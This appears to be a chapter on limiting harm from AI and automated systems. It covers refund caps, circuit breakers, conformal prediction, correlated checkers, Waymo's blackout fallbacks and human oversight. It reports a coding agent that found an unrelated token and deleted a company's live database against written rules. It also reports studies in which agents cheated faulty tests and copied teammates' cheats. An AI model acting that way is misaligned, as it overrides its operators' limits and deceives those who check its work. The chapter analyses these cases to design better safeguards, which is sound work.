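Halving any of the three factors halves the bound, but the shop can cut some factors further than others before it disrupts ordinary business. Suppose customers normally claim about 40 refunds an hour, averaging $18.

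| Change | New bound | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Limit each refund to $25 | $5,800 | Customers with larger claims wait for a person |
| Limit the rate to 80 an hour | $4,700 | Delays on the busiest days |
| Detect and stop in 5 minutes | $830 | Some false stops |
| All three | $170 | All of the above |

The best way to limit the damage here is to stop the fault sooner, because a program can count refunds every second, while a busy manager looks once an hour. This only helps if the program detects the fault. Otherwise, the time to stop is still 70 minutes, or however long it takes someone to notice.

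The bound can also be wrong because it leaves something out. Ten copies of the agent, each with its own limit of 200 refunds an hour, could lose $117,000 in the same 70 minutes, so the limit has to cover all copies together. The bound also counts only refunds, and an agent that can read customers' addresses or email customers can do harm that the $50 limit doesn't prevent.

### Permissions, caps and circuit breakers

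Narrow permissions address that last problem by making whole kinds of harm impossible. The refund agent needs to look up an order and return money to the card that paid for it. If the payment system allows nothing else, someone who tricks the agent may get their own shoes for free, but can't collect other customers' refunds. The payment system has to enforce this limit in its own code, because the agent may misread or ignore an instruction to refund only the original card.

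Staged release limits how many people a new version can reach before anyone has seen it work. If the benefits agency sends an update to 500 households first, a fault that affects one household in 200 has a 92 percent chance of showing up at least once, but one that affects one in 10,000 has only a 5 percent chance. The agency also has to wait long enough to see the result, since an error in a fortnightly payment can take two weeks to appear. The 500 should include households of every kind the agency serves, or a fault may not show up until the next stage.

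An automatic circuit breaker halts a system when some measurement passes a limit. The shop's agent normally pays out about $720 an hour, so a breaker might freeze it once it has paid $1,500 within an hour and keep it frozen until a person resets it. An agent paying the maximum of $10,000 an hour would hit that limit after nine minutes, and the breaker would stop it even if no staff were watching. Knight had an account limit but no breaker to enforce it.

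Breakers do little to stop slow faults. If the agent overpays every refund by $5, the shop loses only $200 an hour and never comes near the $1,500 limit. That adds up to $144,000 over a month, far more than the fast fault could cost. Lowering the limit would catch more slow faults, but it would also freeze the agent on busy days, and staff who reset a breaker every afternoon soon stop asking why it tripped. The shop would do better to look for slow faults by checking a random sample of refunds by hand.

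### A deleted database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. On April 24, 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a login problem. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent a single command. Nine seconds later the live database was gone, along with the backups that Railway kept in the same volume. PocketOS's newest remaining copy was three months old.

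Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he says nothing warned him that it could also delete data. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He points out that Railway did offer tokens limited to a single project, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it far more access than the work required. PocketOS also had written rules telling the agent not to run destructive commands unless asked. These rules didn't stop it, and Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

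The deletion could easily have been reversible. Railway kept a volume's data for 48 hours when a customer deleted it on the website, but erased it immediately when a program sent the same command. Another customer had lost a volume this way eleven days earlier, and a Railway employee confirmed in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the 48-hour window covered only the website. Crane was alerting Railway within ten minutes of the deletion. If the window had covered programs too, he could have cancelled the deletion and lost perhaps a quarter of an hour. Railway has since extended the window to programs, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026).

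PocketOS got its data back because Railway also kept copies at another site in case of fire or hardware failure. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the restoration took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive contacted Crane on Sunday. Before then, the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and more than 30 hours after it Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

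Restoring the data did not undo all the harm. On Saturday, people had arrived to collect cars from firms with no record of their bookings, and Crane had spent the day helping those firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The firms had also been working from the three-month-old copy, so somebody presumably had to merge the weekend's changes with the recovered data. Other actions are even harder to reverse. A bank can refuse to return a mistaken payment, and nobody can make a stranger forget a medical record they have read.

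For some actions that can't be undone, a delay gives staff time to catch mistakes. If the shop held every refund for a day before sending the money, a fault that staff noticed after 70 minutes would cost it nothing. The drawback is that every honest customer would wait a day. Abdelwahab describes Railway's principle as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast", which seems right for deletions because hardly anyone needs data deleted immediately.

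Many agent systems can also restore the agent itself to an earlier point in its work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents and trace each failure to its origin. Restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agents would have repeated the mistake. People have not yet checked the AI's judgments, on which these counts depend. The runs also took place in sandboxes, where almost nothing the agents did reached an outside system. Restoring agents would work less well in real deployments, where an agent with no record of having paid a bill may pay it again.

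A backup is also unproven until someone has restored data from it. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described the loss of a finished season of the Swedish edition of *The Challenge*. The backup system had failed, so the makers had to cut the season again from the raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" and not AI, but backups need testing whatever the cause of the loss. A useful test involves restoring the data onto a separate machine, timing the process, and checking that yesterday's records are there. With such a test, PocketOS would have found that its newest copy was from January.

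### A simple controller that can take over

A circuit breaker acts after something has started to go wrong, which is often too late in a car, so engineers use a *runtime safety monitor*. A complex controller, such as a neural network, normally drives the car. A much simpler controller, which engineers can check thoroughly, monitors a few measurements and takes over when the car nears the point where nothing could keep it safe.

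For a car following a lane, the boundary comes from the stopping distance. If $v$ is the speed, $\tau$ the delay before the brakes bite and $a$ the deceleration, the car needs

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, $d$ is about 37 metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car can travel another 2 metres between checks. So while more than 39 metres of road ahead are clear, the neural network controls the speed without interference. When the clear distance falls to 39 metres, the monitor brakes. The main advantage of this method is that it works without anyone having to understand the neural network.

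The designers must still define "unsafe" in terms that a sensor can measure, and know how wrong the sensor can be. They must also know how fast things can get worse between two checks, and have an action that works from anywhere inside the boundary. On a wet road, the deceleration might be 3 m/s² instead of 6, which increases the stopping distance to about 71 metres, so a monitor designed for a dry road would brake 33 metres too late.

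The weak point of these safeguards is measuring the car's surroundings. A car approved only for freeways in daylight and good weather must be able to detect fog, and the National Academies note that a detector based on machine learning will also make errors. If the monitor gets its distances from the same camera software as the neural network, both will miss any truck that the software misses. Giving the monitor a separate radar would help. The National Academies also recommend an intermediate response between letting the system carry on and taking over from it. For example, a car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead can slow down and move closer until it can.

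Nobody can calculate a safe limit for a conversation, as engineers can calculate a machine's stopping distance, because no instrument measures how near a reply is to doing harm. The same sentence about a drug dose may help a nurse but lead to the death of a person in despair. A chatbot can also go from harmless to harmful in one sentence, with no earlier signs for a monitor to track. Not answering can be dangerous too, for instance when someone asks whether chest pain needs an ambulance. Developers use a second AI model to screen a chatbot's replies, which catches many bad ones, but that model is also a complex system that nobody has fully checked.

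A chatbot's actions are easier to monitor than its words. A few lines of ordinary code can check the amount of a refund, or whether a command would delete live data, before the action goes through. Designers must separately decide what the simple controller should do after it takes over, since stopping a vehicle inside a tunnel may be worse than driving on.

### When to pass a case on

A system can also limit harm by *abstaining*, which means declining to decide the cases it is unsure of and usually handing them to a person. Most systems that sort or predict produce some measure of confidence, so the designer has to choose how much confidence the system needs to decide a case itself.

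Let $p$ be the probability that the system's answer is right, $c_w$ the cost of a wrong answer and $c_p$ the cost of passing the case on. Answering has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_w$. The system should therefore pass the case on when

$$(1-p)\,c_w > c_p \quad\Leftrightarrow\quad p < 1 - \frac{c_p}{c_w}$$

If a wrong decision costs $400 and a caseworker's review costs $20, the system should send a caseworker any case where it has more than a 5 percent chance of being wrong. This assumes the caseworker is always right. If caseworkers err in 3 percent of such cases, the average cost of sending one, including their errors, is $32, and the threshold rises to 8 percent.

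The two kinds of error rarely cost the same, so using one limit for both is usually too crude. Suppose that wrongly refusing a benefit claim costs $1,000, counting the harm to the family, and wrongly paying one costs $200. If a reliable review costs $20, the system should pay when the chance that the claimant is eligible is above 90 percent, refuse only when it is below 2 percent, and send everything in between to a caseworker. An agency that sets its limits this way will automate many approvals and very few refusals.

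The rule fails if the probabilities are wrong. A model that outputs 97 percent confidence but is right 80 percent of the time will decide cases it should have passed to a caseworker. The agency must also have enough caseworkers. If the system passes on 30 percent of 100,000 claims, they have 30,000 to read, and a family may wait months for a decision. If the model's confidence is lower for immigrants because its training data included fewer of them, they will face these delays more often.

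### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* sets a confidence threshold with a guarantee that holds even if the model's probabilities are poor. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to sort letters into appeals, complaints, changes of address and new claims. The office first takes a *calibration set*, say 99 letters that the model did not train on and that staff have sorted correctly. It scores each letter as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct type, so a high score means the model did badly on that letter.

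The office then chooses the share of errors it will accept, $\alpha$, say 10 percent, and puts the scores in order. With $n$ calibration cases, the threshold $\hat q$ is the score in position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

counting from the lowest, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 letters that is the 90th. Suppose the 90th score is 0.85. For every new letter, the office now keeps each type whose score is 0.85 or less, which means each type with a probability of at least 15 percent. A letter that the model rates as 70 percent appeal, 20 percent complaint, 8 percent change of address and 2 percent new claim gets the set {appeal, complaint}. The guarantee is that the set contains the correct type at least 90 percent of the time:

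$$P\bigl(\text{correct type is in the set}\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

If the new letter comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100. So it has a 90 percent chance of ranking among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the correct type. This argument doesn't depend on how the model works or how good it is, though a poor model produces larger sets.

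The office can file a letter automatically when its set has exactly one type and pass on the rest. But the 90 percent rate applies to all letters taken together, and it may be lower for those filed automatically. If half the letters get a single type and all the mistakes are among them, 20 percent of the automatically filed letters will be misfiled.

*Conformal risk control* applies the same idea to the size of a loss, which suits the refund agent better. Let $\lambda$ be the confidence the agent needs before it pays without asking. The loss on a request is the money it pays wrongly, from zero up to a maximum $B$ of $50. Raising $\lambda$ can only reduce this loss, because the agent pays fewer requests by itself, and the method requires that. The shop takes $n$ past requests with known correct answers, calculates the average loss $\hat R(\lambda)$ at each setting, and picks the lowest $\lambda$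 for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The expected loss on the next request is then at most $\alpha$. The second term allows for the chance that the next request causes the largest possible loss. With 999 past requests, that term is 5 cents, so meeting a target of 50 cents per request requires an average past loss of about 45 cents or less. If refunds could reach $500, the term would be 50 cents, and a setting would qualify only if it had lost nothing on the past requests. A cap on each action therefore makes the guarantee easier to meet as well as lowering the worst case.

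Both guarantees are averages over cases. Suppose nine-tenths of the letters are in Dutch, and the sets contain the correct type for 92 percent of them but for only 72 percent of letters in other languages. The overall figure is exactly 90 percent, so the office has technically kept its promise. It can fix the gap between groups by calibrating each one separately, if it knows the groups and has enough letters from each. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so an office with only 99 calibration letters could easily end up with a true rate of 86 or 94 percent.

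The guarantees also hold only if future cases resemble past ones. The National Academies say calibration takes comparatively little data, but the data must match what the system will encounter in use as closely as possible. The Toronto kidney model would have lost any such guarantee when the clinic's images began to arrive in another file format. The problem is worse for a refund agent, because once someone shares online the wording that gets a refund, other customers will copy it.

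### When safeguards fail together

A designer who doesn't trust one checker can add a second. If each misses 5 percent of errors and their misses are independent, they jointly miss $0.05 \times 0.05$, or 0.25 percent. If each misses a share $p$ and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, the share that both miss is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p\,(1-p)$$

| Correlation | Both checkers miss | Second misses, given that the first has |
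|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

If two checkers each miss 5 percent of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second catches only about half of what the first missed, and the pair lets through about ten times as many errors as two independent checkers would. Making checkers more independent can therefore help more than making them more accurate. Lowering the correlation to 0.1 would reduce the errors that get through about as much as keeping it at 0.5 and cutting each checker's miss rate to 1.4 percent.

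A *common-cause failure* occurs when one cause makes several safeguards fail together. One deletion removed both PocketOS's data and its backups because they were stored on the same volume. Two AI checkers can also fail together if they learned from similar text or read the same misleading document. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies to argue that a checker with the same information as the worker adds little. In 68 of their 95 failed runs, the record already contained evidence contradicting the error, and in 60 of those no agent acted on it. They judged that an independent checker reading this neglected evidence could have caught the problem in 70 of the 95 runs, though they did not rerun the agents to test this.

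An organisation can measure the correlation between its own checkers by planting errors. Out of 400 planted errors, two checkers that each miss 5 percent should both miss about one if they are independent, and about ten if the correlation is 0.5. For refunds, a language model pairs well with a simple rule, such as checking that the order exists and hasn't already been refunded. The rule is much less sophisticated than the model, but a persuasive message can't change its result.

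Agents that can see each other's work may also copy each other's faults. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly using one OpenAI model. The agents had to write code for problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would always fail. They were told not to use tricks to get past the test and to report a problem they couldn't solve as specified. Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated, compared with 94 percent of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

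Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the team's records cheated too, nearly all after seeing it marked as rejected. Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each saw the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating a lot when they came before the system had accepted the cheat, but much less afterwards.

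These experiments show faults spreading between agents, which is different from two separate checkers making the same mistake. The AI reviewer was the same model as the workers and still rejected almost every cheat, so a checker that shares the workers' model does not always miss their faults. Models also differ. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Designers should keep checkers from seeing each other's verdicts, and mark work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see, as Vaid suggests. Removing rejected cheats from the shared records may also help, though nobody has tested that yet.

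Adding agents can weaken a safeguard even when none of them cheats. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it could not do both. Even a program that treated 27 of the 28 sepsis patients in the test and nobody else would have cost $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between the safety target and the cost limit.

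A single agent usually made safer choices than a team of nine agents running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's detection rate for sepsis was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, so it missed 16 to 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 1 point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A good result from one agent, or from one team on one task, is therefore poor evidence of how safely another team will act.

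Diffusion of responsibility seems to have been the main cause on the sepsis task. Each agent in the team had its own module to write, so the team was less likely to test the finished program on patient data and less likely to fix any harm it found. Differences in testing, discovering harm and trying to fix it statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap. The link was much weaker on the news task. All the models were Anthropic's, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also judged from the transcripts who had tested and fixed what.

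Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. They got the best results when the team's coordinator wrote down the safety requirements at the start and gave one agent responsibility for meeting them and permission to change any file.

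## What must a fallback do, and when do fallbacks fail?

After a circuit breaker freezes the shop's refund agent, customers still want their refunds. Someone or something else has to serve them, or they have to wait. Fallbacks come in four main kinds, and one system may use several.

| Fallback | In a benefits office | In a driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in a safe state | Make no new decisions, but keep paying current claimants | Park off the road |
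| Continue with reduced function | Decide only the simplest claims | Drive slowly and avoid freeways |
| Switch to a simpler system | Apply fixed rules instead of the model | Let a basic controller steer to the kerb and brake |
| Hand over to people | Caseworkers decide the claims | A remote worker advises the car |

Stopping is safe when doing nothing causes little harm. If the refund agent is off for a day, some customers will be annoyed. But a ventilator that stops can kill a patient within minutes, and an aircraft in flight can't stop at all. Where the system stops also matters. A car can stop at the kerb without getting in the way, but if it stops on a tram line it blocks every tram behind it.

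A fallback has to start before harm occurs, work without relying on whatever has failed, have enough capacity for everyone who needs it at once, and last until the normal system returns.

### Where may a driverless car stop?

The engineering standard SAE J3016 sorts automated driving into levels. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the car alerts them. At level 4, the car must be able to reach a *minimal risk condition* by itself. This is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip can't continue. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, several companies say their cars enter this state, typically by pulling over, if the cars can't reach remote staff in time.

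The term doesn't say how low the risk has to be. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith says in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he has been pushing for four years to add a minimum standard that any such stop would have to meet. He thinks a car arguably belongs at level 3 if, while waiting for remote help, it pauses in a live traffic lane in a way that a human driver would not. On that view, a company could not call such a car level 4 just because nobody is in it.

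Smith's argument is convincing, because a car standing still in a junction is unlikely to hit anyone but may hold up an ambulance. The minimum standard can't be absolute, though, because a car whose steering has failed may have to stop where it is. Smith's wording allows for this by comparing the car with a competent human driver in the same position.

The stopped state also has to last. On July 4, 2026, Waymo cars idling in San Francisco's holiday gridlock ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours, Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*.

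### A blackout in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a power failure left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity. At one point it affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city, where Waymo ran about 1,000 driverless taxis.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 on the day of the blackout, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But when its software is uncertain, a car may send a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and it waits at the junction for the answer. Waymo had set up these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars. During the blackout, many requests came in at once, the remote staff fell behind, and waiting cars added to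 the traffic jams.

The times come from two official filings, Waymo's (2026) account to the state regulator and SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also presents the views of the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation behind the outage and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
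| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power, and city dispatchers start calling its emergency hotline |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher reports a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
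| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | Reports of Waymo cars causing problems reach their peak |

Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and some stops had ordinary causes such as a traffic jam. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, someone had to come and move a car at least 63 times.

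The city's records suggest a worse afternoon than Waymo's do. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals in the first hours, but dispatchers were calling its hotline about two hours before the surge. Those calls may have had other causes. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved, but the city documented at least four such incidents and thinks its staff were too busy to record them all.

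Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that experts first suspected the cars had lost their phone signal. It also quotes a criticism from the former federal safety adviser Missy Cummings that holds even without that theory. "This is not an edge case," she said, because California often loses power. In Fortune (2025), the safety engineer Philip Koopman called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That fits Waymo's own explanation that its cars could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out but were waiting for permission.

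The hotline was supposed to let the city get stuck cars moved. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo later told city supervisors that the surge in requests had also slowed its answers to the hotline, which makes this a common-cause failure. The mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive. There had been a warning six months earlier, on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers called five times without an effective response and Waymo acted only after the mayor texted.

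### How many people does a fallback need?

The average number of staff busy answering requests is

$$\text{people busy} = \frac{\text{cars} \times \text{minutes per answer}}{\text{minutes between one car's requests}}$$

If 1,000 cars each send one request an hour and each request takes a minute to answer, about 17 people are busy at any time. If each car sends a request every five minutes, the company needs 200 people.

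Suppose it has 25 people on duty, which is more than enough on an ordinary day. In a blackout they can still give only 25 answers a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets one every 40 minutes. A car spends four of those minutes driving, one getting its answer and the other 35 waiting. At any moment, about 875 of the cars are stopped, waiting for an answer.

Doubling the staff to 50 would still leave about 750 cars waiting. If the cars' confidence instead rose enough that each sent a request only every 50 minutes, about 20 people would be busy and the original 25 would be enough. When one cause affects every car, reducing requests helps far more than any realistic increase in staff.

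The real blackout was much milder than this, with about two long stops per car over 11 hours. But the staffing is realistic. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty for 3,000 cars, or 23 per 1,000. Outsiders can't complete the calculation because all seven companies that Markey's office asked refused to say how often their cars need help.

Waymo's main changes follow the same logic. It can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for fewer confirmations. A sudden rise in requests about dead traffic signals now also sets off an internal alert. On December 20, nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension.

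A company can also take cars off the road, but cars returning to the depot have to cross dark junctions too. If each car sends a request every five minutes, 25 staff can keep only 125 cars moving freely. These problems may partly explain why reports peaked after Waymo suspended service. It is safer to park the cars nearby first and bring them back in small groups, which Waymo says it did.

The order of the queue also matters. Smith noticed that some of the stuck cars were blocking others, so answering requests in the order they arrived could give a car permission to move while another car still blocked it. He suspects that the industry manages such queues badly. Waymo has since told the supervisors that it now sorts problems by priority.

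### What regulators did

California's motor vehicle department issued new rules for autonomous vehicles on April 28, 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that companies must now describe how their cars reach a minimal risk condition. Since July 1, they have also had to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds.

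The 30-second rule addresses the hotline failure. The requirement to describe a minimal risk condition is weaker than the minimum standard Smith wants, because a company can accurately describe a poor stopping place. Companies must also report each "immobilization", defined as a stop in a live lane that ends with someone retrieving the car or driving it. A car that blocks a street for 20 minutes and drives on after receiving an answer doesn't count, so most of the 1,593 stops would have gone unreported.

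A second state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, licenses the taxi service. In May it asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, and in August it approved the company's expansion. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout, but commission staff ruled the objection outside the scope of their review, according to the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). Their job was to check that Waymo's safety plan met the commission's requirements, not to test whether it would work.

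Later events suggest that the problem was wider than dark traffic lights. After the July 4 gridlock, the mayor wrote that the manual overrides for emergency crews had reportedly not worked as designed (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, cars that couldn't get through flooded streets caused more jams, and Waymo paused its service (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). The following Monday, it withdrew its whole San Francisco fleet from 4 a.m., before the next storms arrived (Barmann, *Monday Morning Headlines*, 2026). If someone can forecast the trouble, withdrawing the cars early is a better fallback than having them stop in the flood.

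### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

Financial regulators in Britain test for this kind of weakness under what they call operational resilience. A bank must identify its important services, decide how much disruption to each would be tolerable, and show that it can stay within that limit in a severe but plausible scenario. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) argues that firms should treat AI the same way, because even when a model is accurate, fair and well documented, the service can collapse if the model becomes unavailable.

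Shelby's central claim is that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". Many firms write down that staff will take over if the AI fails. Shelby would count this as a safeguard, rather than a "fictional" fallback, only if the manual route has staff who can still do the work without the AI and who do it often enough to keep their skills.

He sorts a firm's uses of AI by what would happen if the AI disappeared. A use is *substitutable* if the firm could switch to another model or supplier in time, *degradable* if it could continue with a reduced or manual service, and *irreducible* if it has no workable alternative. A bank that replaces its rule-based payment-monitoring software with a machine-learning model, and then scraps the old rules, may have made this use irreducible without noticing.

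Dependence can also grow gradually. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank gets 10,000 queries a day, its chatbot answers 9,000, and 20 employees answer 50 each. If the chatbot fails, those employees can handle a tenth of the queries. The bank can address the obvious objection to Shelby's tests, their cost, by deciding in advance which queries can't wait. Keeping another 180 people ready would wipe out the savings, but if lost cards and blocked payments make up 8 percent of queries, the 20 employees can handle all 800, as long as something sorts the urgent queries from the rest.

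Shelby offers reasoning and stylised examples, not data. The blackout supports his argument but also shows that his three tests need to cover a surge in requests. Waymo's remote workers were on duty and answered requests every day, so an inspector visiting on an ordinary day would probably have passed them. Koopman told Axios that Waymo should hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. The city wants regulators to require joint exercises that become more demanding as fleets grow, and a law article quoted by Smart Cities Dive calls for compulsory simulations. An inexpensive first test would replay a day's requests to the staff at ten times the normal speed.

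A fallback also does nothing if nobody switches to it. Shelby describes a credit model that drifts but still answers every application on time, so the bank's monitoring shows no outage. He therefore wants firms to decide beforehand how many errors count as a failure.

### Do people lose the skill?

The best-known evidence on whether staff can still work without AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun routinely using AI software to mark suspicious spots on the screen. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent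 confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), as HMP Global Learning Network reports.

If AI caused the drop, doctors missed adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes at the clinics could explain some or all of the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution for this reason in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The review *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the result as a hypothesis to test.

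A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
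|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the rate without AI runs from about 23 to 31 percent, so a moderate loss remains possible. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small study, found that trainees who had learned with AI did better later.

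The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. But that would be little help when a hospital's software suddenly fails, because its doctors would be in the same position as the Polish ones.

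AI could still be worth using even if it reduces doctors' skill. In one randomised trial cited by *Augmentation or erosion?*, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. If a clinic's detection rate rose 14.4 points with the software and fell 6 points without it, its overall rate would improve as long as the software was available for more than about 30 percent of examinations. But the experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from AI, so a clinic like theirs would have no benefit to offset a loss of skill. Regular sessions without the software might maintain doctors' skills, but none of these studies tested that.

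### Who waits when the fallback takes over?

Many of the people affected when Waymo's fallback failed were not its customers, including the patient waiting for the ambulance and the passengers on a public transit vehicle that was delayed for 41 minutes by stuck Waymo cars. Smith says that emergency crews in San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" driverless cars, since public employees spend time moving them.

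Keeping the cars off the road burdens people who still need to travel. Smith told ABC7 that a janitor still has to get home at night and an emergency room technician still has to reach the hospital. Several organisations of blind people supported Waymo's expansion, and a blind passenger may have fewer alternatives than a tourist. A company that withdraws its service before a storm could reserve some human-driven taxis for the riders who depend on it most.

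Unfairness is harder to see in an office because the fallback runs every day. Suppose a benefits system decides clear claims in a day and sends the rest to caseworkers, who take 30 days. It sends caseworkers 10 percent of claims from people with ordinary papers and 30 percent from people with foreign ones. The first group waits 3.9 days on average and the second 9.7. An audit that compared only error rates could find no difference between the groups.

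The office should therefore record, for each group, how often the system passes claims on and how long people then wait. The manual route may also shut people out. Many deaf claimants can't use a telephone line, and someone paid by the hour may not be able to spend 53 minutes on hold. The office can reduce the harm by taking the most urgent claims first and making a provisional payment to anyone who has waited more than a week, though it may later have to ask some of them to repay it.

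## When does human oversight catch failures?

A fallback can start only after someone or something notices that the system needs it. Human oversight is supposed to catch the failures that the system doesn't report. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80 percent of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

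Having a person in the process is not enough. Baltimore County's reviewers cancelled the gun alert at Kenwood High School within two minutes, but had no reliable way to make sure the principal knew it had been cancelled. Idaho's appeal officials heard complaints about the Medicaid formula, but did not feel entitled to question it.

### What an overseer has to do

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system, and intervening when necessary, to reduce the risks of using it for a particular task. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, having a person sign off on every decision is useful only if that person changes some of the decisions that would have hurt someone.

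Their framework has two layers. In a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in head scans, the *task layer* contains the software, the radiologists who read its flags and the hospital's procedures. The *oversight layer* contains the people who monitor the task layer, such as a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a safety officer who checks for drift, along with their tools and rules. One person can work in both layers, as when a radiologist overrides a wrong flag and reports that such flags keep appearing.

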